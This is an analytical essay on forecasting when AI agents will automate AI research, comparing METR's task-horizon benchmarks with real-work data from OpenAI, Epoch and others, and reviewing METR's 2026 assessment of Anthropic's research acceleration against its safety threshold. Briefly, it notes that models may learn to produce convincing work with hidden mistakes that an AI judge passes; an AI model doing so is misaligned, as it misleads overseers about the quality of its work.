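Agents do worse on real work than on METR's test tasks. How far this moves a crossing date depends on whether the shortfall stays the same or grows. A constant shortfall, or gap in level, causes a fixed delay. For example, if the horizon on real work is always a tenth as long as the horizon in tests, and both double every 3.6 months, real work reaches any given length 3.3 doublings, or 12 months, after the tests do. A growing shortfall, or gap in slope, causes a delay that keeps getting longer. If the two horizons are equal today but the one for real work takes 7.2 months to double, then after two years the test horizon will have grown about a hundredfold and the real one about tenfold. A gap in slope therefore causes larger errors in longer-range forecasts.

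### How test tasks differ from jobs

METR has listed many of the differences between its tasks and real work, and Witkin quotes the list in Transformer. A program scores every task, so the answer must be in a form that a program can check, which leaves little room for open-ended work or for judging what is worth doing. No task involves cooperating or competing with another agent. Few tasks require the agent to conserve a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. An agent that breaks a program during a test can usually try again, but an engineer who deletes a customer's data may be unable to recover it.

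The tests also require little background knowledge. METR's tasks come with the information needed to do them, while employees rely on months of experience with the code, their colleagues and what has already failed. Agents lack that experience, as did the contractors who were much slower than the maintainers of METR's own software. Lee adds that in a real workplace it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, that goals change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

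In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI give further reasons why benchmarks can make AI look more capable than it is. They point out that many benchmarks compare new models with older ones rather than with people, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark.

All of this would make agents less successful at real tasks of a given length, which is a gap in level. There would also be a gap in slope if agents were improving more slowly at the parts of the job that the tests leave out than at the parts they cover. One reason to expect this is that reinforcement learning works best on work that a program can score. It is harder to use for work such as choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America.

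### Messier tasks and stricter standards

Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in their suite on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether a resource is limited, whether the problem is novel and whether the environment changes while the agent is working. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But their success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

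This is some of the best evidence that the delay is fixed, but the tasks cover a narrow range of messiness. Even the messiest are scored automatically, and the agent has no colleagues to consult. The comparison also stops in early 2025, so it can't show whether the later expansion of reinforcement learning helped agents more on clean tasks than on messy ones. Kwa and colleagues don't rule out meaningfully slower growth on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job.

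They also read the records of 31 failed attempts by a GPT-4 version from November 2023 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed in 12 of its attempts, and o1 did so in two. GPT-4 gave up too early in eight attempts and o1 in 16. This doesn't prove that o1 gave up more readily, because it passed more tasks and so its failures came from harder ones. Agents still seemed to struggle when they got no feedback on their progress or had to seek out information they hadn't been given.

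The horizon of 2024 models doubled every 143 days on METR's tasks but about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from large open-source projects, even though tests built from real software might be expected to show slower growth. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the human times were estimated. The benchmark's annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. If they underestimated the easy fixes most, the horizons of the weaker, earlier models came out too short, and growth looked too fast. The way people estimate task times can therefore account for an entire difference in growth rate between two sets of tasks.

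Time horizons differ much more between fields. Those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, so a large gap between test results and some kinds of real work would not be unusual.

Project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief news summary. If they rejected half at every task length, an agent that passed every short task would still get only 50% of its work accepted. Its 50% horizon would shrink to almost nothing, and it would have no 80% horizon. The real effect must be milder, because maintainers also send back code written by people, and an agent can often fix a fault once someone points it out. But a stricter standard shortens horizons most at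 high success rates.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI has measured how its coding agents do on the tasks its own researchers give them. Nobody designed these tasks as tests. In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often agents completed them without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

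Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates for broader categories between August and October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

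Both the success rates and the human times are estimates. In its first report, in September, OpenAI explained that an AI agent, which it called an "agentic classifier", judged whether each task had succeeded. The company left out cases with uncertain outcomes and any point on its chart that represented fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated the method for November, so some details may have changed.

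An AI judge of this kind can make agents look better than they are. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, and the judge may miss them. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably also removes much of the work whose quality is hard to assess, and METR's tests are weakest on that kind of work.

Other features of the data make agents look worse. A researcher may give an agent an ambiguous request, or one that nobody could fulfil, and the agent's tools may break. METR tries to remove such faults from its suite. In the November figures, a task also counts as a failure if a person had to step in, even when a single sentence of guidance would have been enough. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. If that share also applied to the November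 data for March, agents completed 13% of these tasks alone and more than 26% when successes with help are included.

The rise between March and October is harder to interpret because researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that they may have changed the mix as the models improved. In January they used agents mainly to write research and infrastructure code. By August they were using agents more for everything, notably for technical help and monitoring runs, which agents now do best. If a fifth of all tasks shifted from work with a 35% success rate to work with a 75% rate, the average would rise by eight percentage points without any improvement in the agents. That is about a third of the 23-point rise for tasks of two to four hours. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating higher-level work, which could hide some real improvement. The published averages don't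 show which effect was larger.

### A gap of 33 times

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to argue that both the level and the slope of the benchmark trend are badly misleading. He calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. A similar chart that Google DeepMind published with Gemini 4 Argon gives about nine minutes. Horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Google has published data for only one period, so the growth of its horizon can't be measured.

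He has already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for broken tools. He reports that uncertainty about this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. He also acknowledges that METR expected a gap of up to ten times, because an expert in a particular field is often much faster than a generally skilled programmer.

At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap in level would delay a crossing date by only about five doublings, or 18 months. A 41-fold gap would add one more month. Naam himself observes that even a hundredfold gap amounts to seven doublings, or about two years.

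Part of the gap may come from how human time is measured rather than from a difference in ability. METR times people who are new to a project. OpenAI estimates how long a human would take, and if it has its own researchers in mind, its estimate for the same work would be much shorter than METR's. Kwa and colleagues found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Counted in doublings, a 5-fold difference would then explain almost half of Naam's OpenAI gap, and an 18-fold difference more than 80%. The delay would still matter to anyone asking when agents can replace those researchers. But a forecaster who defines a dangerous horizon in METR's hours should not add the delay, because the threshold and the measurement already use the same units.

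The 80% horizon is also a poor measure for comparing tests with real work. Moss, who thinks METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long, would attribute most of the gap to METR's curve. In real work, a small share of impossible requests greatly shortens the 80% horizon. If a fifth of requests were impossible, even an agent that completed all the others would succeed only 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon would be no longer than the shortest tasks.

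OpenAI's four averages allow a rough estimate at 50%. Take the middle of the shorter band as 2.8 hours and the middle of the longer one as 5.7 hours, and draw METR's logistic curve through the success rates for each month:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure at 80% is close to Naam's, although his includes an adjustment that this calculation leaves out. At 50%, METR's horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, roughly 18 times the 2.2 hours on OpenAI's tasks. This gap is smaller than the one at 80%, but it is still more than four doublings, or 15 months at the faster rate.

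The growth rates differ even more. The odds of success rose 3.6-fold on the longer tasks and 2.9-fold on the shorter ones, so the curve of success rate against task length became flatter. When a curve flattens and also shifts to the right, the task length at which it crosses 50% can increase a lot while the length at which it crosses 80% barely changes. By this estimate, progress on real work has been much slower than METR's trend at 80% success, as Naam argues, but only somewhat slower at 50%.

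The 19-month doubling time at 80% could easily be wrong, because each month's curve is fitted to only two success rates and the 80% horizons lie far below the shorter band of task lengths. If 10% of requests were impossible in both months, the doubling time at 80% would fall from 19 months to 9, and the doubling time at 50% would fall only from 5 months to 4.4. If instead a change in the mix of tasks added eight percentage points to both October success rates, the doubling time at 50% would rise to 9 months. OpenAI's averages are therefore consistent with real-work horizons that are shorter than METR's but grow at a similar rate, and also with growth at less than half the speed of METR's trend.

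The difference matters a great deal for long tasks. These are the dates on which agents would reach a work-month of OpenAI's research tasks, starting from the October estimates:

| Success rate | D = 3.6 months | D = 5 months | D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | August 2028 | May 2029 | June 2030 |
| 80% | July 2029 | August 2030 | March 2032 |

On METR's tests, the corresponding dates at the faster rate are April 2027 and January 2028. If the 80% horizon on real work doubled only every 19 months, it would reach a work-month in about 2041.

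None of these dates applies to all research. Agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring runs and 25% at writing serving code. If the two kinds of task were equally long and October's curve applied to each, that difference would correspond to about five doublings in task length, which is as large as the gap between OpenAI's tasks and the benchmarks. Agents may be able to take over monitoring experiments long before they can write the software those experiments run on.

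### Judgment and open-ended work

OpenAI's figures cover tasks that a researcher has already chosen and described. Its staff still think they are better than AI at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. In November 2026, METR reported two tests of this kind of judgment in the update by Kinniment and colleagues that introduced TH2.

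One test asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The other asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than humans. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised by the results. He welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed. The tests show that models fall far short on work that resembles METR's own. They can't yet show how fast that gap is closing, because models can improve a lot and still score zero on a hard test.

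In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton-led team gave agents longer and more realistic projects. The team obtained the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers and had agents investigate them for up to six days, with thousands of dollars of credits and computing power. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

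The team then spent more than a hundred hours studying the agents' records. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them because of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When they ran AI reviews of their own drafts, the reviews raised many of the objections that the experts later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their credits unspent. This resembles the early abandonment that Kwa and colleagues had noticed in o1, although here the agents had no test to show that they had failed.

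Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. How the agents failed is more informative. They left time and money unused, so more running time would not have helped, and the length of the task was not the only problem.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch held their work to the standards it expects of its employees. Hong and colleagues report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. This is not a success rate, because an article that meets two-thirds of the criteria may still be unfit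 to publish.

Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard, even though two have the highest scores on the ECI, the index forecasters use to infer horizons. A high ECI score is therefore not enough to predict that a model can do this work to a professional standard. The results do suggest some progress. In February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. But his tasks and marking were different, so the change from that result to 65% can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

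Agents look better on real work that has a clear score. METR had six models work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, so the easy improvements were gone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR compared how much agents and people must spend to get the same improvement. The agent is cheaper up to a certain budget, which METR calls the "expenditure horizon", and the human is cheaper beyond it. METR put this horizon between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model.

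GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR's very uncertain estimate is that people need about 16 hours for each 1%. At the assumed rate of $150 an hour, the break-even budget of $3,300 would buy about 20 hours of human work. That figure is much closer to the horizons of this generation of models in METR's suite than to the 2.2 hours on OpenAI's tasks, though a break-even budget and a 50% success rate measure different things. The comparison suggests that agents do relatively well on real problems when a program can score every attempt, and that much of the gap elsewhere comes from specifying and judging the work.

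### Telling a delay from slower growth

The most direct test would be for OpenAI to keep a fixed sample of its researchers' requests, with the code and data as they stood at the time, and run each new model on them. Changes in what researchers delegate would not affect the result. If the time horizon on this sample doubled about as fast as METR's, the two would differ in level but not in growth rate. The sample would have to include requests from every kind of work, because a rising average could hide a lack of progress on serving code or experiment design. It would also have to stay out of the models' training data, or it would soon be no better than other benchmarks as a measure of real work.

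People should attempt some of the same requests as the models. If OpenAI's researchers and outside contractors both did them, the ratio of their times would show how much of the factor of 33 comes from timing different people. Their failures would show how many requests are ambiguous or impossible, which would settle the largest uncertainty about the 80% horizon. Human reviewers would also need to check some of the work that the AI judge passed. If the judge accepts work with hidden mistakes, growth could look faster than it is as models learn to produce more convincing work.

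Repeating the same tests of judgment over several generations of models would provide useful evidence. If scores rose steadily, even from a very low start, that would suggest a delay. If successive models could complete longer and longer tasks that a program can score, but the evaluations they designed remained useless, that would be strong evidence of a lasting difference in growth.

Even OpenAI's published averages could become informative within a year. If its 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months from October 2026 and the curve keeps its shape, agents should complete about 71% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided in October 2027, compared with about 54% if the horizon doubles every seven months. A plausible shift in the mix of tasks could cause about half of that 17-point difference, so the averages would be far more convincing alongside results from a fixed sample.

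## What task horizon would automate AI research

Even with a perfect record of how agents perform on real work, a forecaster would have to specify what task horizon is long enough to automate AI research before predicting when that will happen. The thresholds that AI companies have set for themselves don't include such a number.

### What the companies' thresholds count

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to its models' abilities, sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Luisa Rodriguez describes it on the 80,000 Hours podcast as the point where AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

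The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each set two thresholds for AI research automation.

| Threshold | Condition | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Labour |
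| OpenAI, "Critical" | Either a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Labour or speed |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Speed |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at about the same total cost | Labour |

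Anthropic's speed condition is a doubling, OpenAI's is a factor of five, and Google DeepMind gives no factor. Speeding up research is also different from replacing researchers. A company might double its pace by giving every researcher an excellent assistant, without replacing anybody. It could also automate a whole team's research by replacing the team with agents that cost the same and work no faster.

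None of the conditions is stated in terms of task length. To use METR's trend line to predict when one of these thresholds will be reached, a forecaster has to assume that the condition will hold once agents reach a certain horizon.

### The bridging assumptions

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to tasks that take a person a month of work. They took this milestone from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had argued that an AI that could outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task could also write large software applications and make new scientific discoveries. A month is also a plausible length for one AI research project, from idea to written result.

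They did not claim that AI research would be automated at that horizon, though many readers drew similar conclusions. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected in 2025 that people had taken the trend as confirmation that AI able to replace most remote workers would arrive within five years. It argued that the data showed little about when such AI would arrive, beyond some evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* links task length to automated research more loosely. It suggests that agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade, and cites economic models in which automated research then compresses many years of progress into months.

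The AI Futures Project requires a much longer horizon. Its milestone is the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its model, the project first set the required 80% horizon at three work-years, then later cut it to one. One reason to require such a long horizon is that METR's tasks are cleaner than real jobs. An agent that can finish a self-contained year-long project might still struggle with a few months' work on a large program that hundreds of people are changing at once.

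Starting from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and assuming exponential growth, these requirements give the following dates:

| Requirement | Date if D = 3.6 months | Date if D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon of a work-month | April 2027 | April 2028 |
| 80% horizon of a work-month | January 2028 | August 2029 |
| 80% horizon of one work-year | February 2029 | September 2031 |
| 80% horizon of three work-years | July 2029 | August 2032 |

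The forecast date for automating AI research shifts by up to 27 months at the faster doubling time, and up to 52 months at the slower one, depending on the required task horizon. The AI Futures Project lowered its requirement from three work-years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings and brings the date forward by less than six months at the faster rate and 11 months at the slower one.

The project's own forecasts are earlier than the table suggests, because its model allows for superexponential growth and for AI speeding up research along the way. At the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had a median forecast of late 2029 for the automated coder, meaning he thought it was as likely as not to exist by then. In April 2026 he moved his median up to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his own up by a similar amount. An automated coder would not fully automate AI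 research, since somebody would still have to decide which experiments are worth running. The project has a separate, later milestone for an AI that can do the whole job, which it calls the superhuman AI researcher.

Kwa doubts that the task horizon is well enough defined to support such forecasts, and early in 2026 he built a simpler timelines model that doesn't use it. The model assumes that the share of AI research done by AI rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. If AI does a share f of the work, people only have to do the rest, so the same human labour produces 1/(1 − f) times as much research. That is twice as much when AI does half the work, ten times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. According to the newsletter Natural20, the model projects that AI will do 99% of the tasks in AI research by 2032.

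Kwa's model replaces the horizon requirement with two other unknowns, the share of the work that AI does today and how quickly that share rises with effective compute. Both are hard to measure, but they relate more directly to the thresholds. The model also shows that the two kinds of threshold can be far apart. Human labour goes twice as far when AI does half the work, long before AI does 99% of it. Doubling the pace of progress takes more automation, because progress also depends on computing power. If progress rose only with the square root of labour, it would double when labour went four times as far, which happens when AI does three-quarters of the work.

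Benjamin Todd also extrapolates a share of work directly, using Anthropic's estimates of how much of its research Claude leads. Rodriguez reports that this share rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August, with people still supervising. Todd projects from these figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating it fully by the end of that year, according to thezvi. Kwa's model puts near-full automation about five years later. A few months of data from the lower part of such a curve are weak evidence about its top, and companies presumably hand over the easiest work first.

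### The warning in METR's May 2026 review

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon METR put at about 12 hours, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but it found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone.

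Much of that evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people are poor at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

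METR accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was low, mainly because of evidence from after its release. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated research in any of them.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Showing that a model can't replace researchers is weak evidence about how much faster they work with it. METR recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would reveal progress earlier, and in August METR staff went into the company to look for such evidence.

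### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw estimates of how much more efficient the company's algorithms had become.

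In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive to share with METR. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

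METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that wasn't public. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. The redacted evidence might not have settled the question, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

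The main evidence that remained public is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Anthropic's version combines scores from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few benchmarks link these scores to those in Epoch's public index, so the two indices are not directly comparable. To look for acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

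METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress after October 2025 was 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress in a year as it used to make in two. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae reports that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models, which are unreleased. The Indian Express lists three whose training ended between July and October.

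METR's overall estimate is that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate also draws on the evidence Anthropic removed. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range is a judgement about everything that could be wrong, while the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only statistical error in the index.

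Many specialists had expected a smaller speedup. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risks of advanced AI, had predicted that AI would make research 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, and thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and that the result makes him think superintelligence within one to two years is substantially more likely.

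### Whether the index really doubled its pace

Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the index give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent speed-up was the company catching up with its rivals. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the benchmarks than other developers do, so comparisons with them understate its progress.

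The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at about 1.4, for a different reason. Anthropic trained Mythos with far more computing power than earlier models, and a much larger training run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Forecasters should leave that jump out when they extend the trend. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 in the year after October 2025. If five of the 19 points came from a one-off jump, the lasting rate would be 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one.

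Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left public. Rodriguez adds that the redacted evidence made METR take the estimate of a doubling more seriously. Outsiders can't assess Shlegeris's reply, but they can check part of the comparison with other companies. The economist Karthik Tadepalli did so hoping to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

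The index, like METR's task horizon, covers only work that is easy to grade. This is a larger source of uncertainty, because nobody has shown that messier work sped up by as much. In some fields, though, easily graded work could understate the speedup. METR points out that models' scores in mathematics have not risen much faster than before, although AI is now helping to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

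### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours at a stretch, and staff described research they could not have done otherwise. One told METR that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

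The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute the faster progress to increased inputs. A company that hires more researchers, buys more data or runs more experiments should progress faster even if its AI doesn't help. These inputs could explain the acceleration even if training compute is ruled out. Rodriguez answers that a hiring spree, new data or a breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

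The two explanations partly overlap, because AI labour is also an input that a company buys. If Anthropic spends ten times as much on running agents and its research speeds up, both AI and the larger budget have caused the speed-up. The distinction hardly matters for a threshold defined as AI doubling the pace of research, but it does matter for predicting later progress. A speed-up that depends on a rising budget levels off when the budget does, unless the loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe has become strong enough to sustain itself.

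People still direct the work, and Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds them up mainly as an assistant. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So although the pace of progress had roughly doubled, automation was still some way off when measured by a labour threshold such as Google DeepMind's.

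### Faster workers and faster progress

In October, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold speed-up. This was twice the speed-up they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, and far larger than the acceleration in the index.

These figures do not measure the pace of progress. Suppose AI makes a researcher 12 times as fast at tasks that used to fill half the week. Those tasks now take about 0.04 weeks and the rest still takes 0.5, so the researcher finishes a week's work in 0.54 weeks and is 1.8 times as fast overall. A researcher surveyed right after using AI for the tasks where it helps most may well report a 12-fold speedup.

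Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition of "four times as productive", which Anthropic had earlier claimed its staff had become. The claim is true under this definition if Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI and have all its technical employees do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

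Kwa (2026) tried to avoid relying on self-reports by using the amount of code merged. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output.

A common model of production, which is a rough guide here, treats output as the product of coding and other work, each raised to the power of its share of the original working time. If coding took half of the time, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If coding took a third, output doubles.

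The result depends on the extra code being useful. If every research result needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, and each had taken half of the time, even code that took no time to write would only double the number of results. Researchers would then have no use for eight times as much code. A commenter on Kwa's note suggests that teams can now use the extra code to test many more ideas, but find good ones about as often as before. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. He says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

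### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own line

Anthropic's public risk report of August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR was allowed to read, was less certain. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two.

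Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It also concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

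Ajeya Cotra's reading that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration is right if the threshold refers to the total pace of progress and METR's central estimate is correct. It is less clear if only AI's contribution counts, as Rodriguez's description of the threshold implies. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. At the same 80% share, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace for AI alone to double it, which is well within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. METR also acknowledges that progress in the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

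With errors this large, no measurement could show whether Anthropic was just below or just above a factor of two. When to add safeguards therefore depends on where the burden of proof lies. If the company adds them only once the evidence shows that it has crossed the line, it could wait until the low end of the interval is above two. If it adds them as soon as it can't rule out a crossing, it should have acted when the high end passed two, which happened well before November.

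Anthropic's position changed quickly after METR published. McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy. That week's stock-market filing still described crossing the threshold only as possibly imminent. According to Rodriguez, the latest filing states that Anthropic has crossed it, based on the current pace and what the company expects of its next models, and that it is still evaluating the implications.

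### Doubling the pace with week-long tasks

METR's assessment is the first to test the bridging assumptions against a company's internal data. By October 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra. That is two doublings short of a work-month and 5.6 short of a work-year, yet Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled.

Anthropic's unreleased models may have had longer horizons than that. Suppose the index had been rising by 14 points a year, Epoch's rate for the field, and Anthropic's later pace was 1.9 times as fast, or about 27 points a year. At Naam's five points per doubling, the horizon would double 2.7 times in the six months after Mythos Preview, growing from 16 hours to about 100. This calculation is rough, because Anthropic's index is not directly comparable with Epoch's and the 16-hour starting horizon is only a lower bound. It still suggests that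 Anthropic's best models could have been less than one doubling short of a work-month.

A forecaster who used one work-month as the horizon for Anthropic's threshold would have expected AI to cross it in April 2027 at the faster doubling time, about six months too late. A horizon of one work-year at 80% would have given February 2029. Neither Kwa and colleagues nor the AI Futures Project proposed these horizons for only a doubling of the pace, so the late dates don't refute their assumptions about automation. They do show that a horizon chosen for replacing researchers is much too long for predicting when AI will speed them up.

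Other guesses were more accurate. Kwa and colleagues had expected substantial automation of AI research at horizons of tens of hours, and Rein had named 40 hours as the level at which METR would become much more concerned. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a speed-up of this size doesn't come until early 2027.

People can get much more out of an agent than its horizon suggests by dividing a project into shorter tasks. For example, by METR's formula with a slope β of 0.4, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would finish a 160-hour research project alone 31% of the time, which is far too unreliable to replace the researcher. If the researcher instead splits the project into four 40-hour tasks and spends ten hours specifying and checking each, the agent would succeed at two on average. If the researcher then does the other two from scratch, the project takes 120 hours of human work and is 1.3 times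 as fast. If the agent's failed attempts are good enough to halve the work left on those two tasks, the project takes 80 hours of human work and is twice as fast.

In this example the speed-up depends heavily on how long it takes to check and repair the agent's work, and METR's horizon includes neither. Two companies whose agents had the same horizon could therefore see very different gains, and a company could gain substantially from better ways of working without any change in its agents' horizon. OpenAI's data are consistent with this, since people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

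Acceleration is also gradual, so no single horizon marks its start. Anthropic's pace began to change around October 2025, when the leading public model in METR's series, GPT-5, had a horizon of about three and a half hours on TH1.1. A year later, horizons were somewhere between 40 and 100 hours, and the pace had about doubled. Two points from one company are not enough to draw a curve, especially since other causes contributed to the first. But they suggest that a forecaster should relate each horizon to an expected speed-up, with a wide range around it, instead of waiting for one critical length. METR could improve the estimate by measuring a company's pace and the horizons of its unreleased models at the same time.

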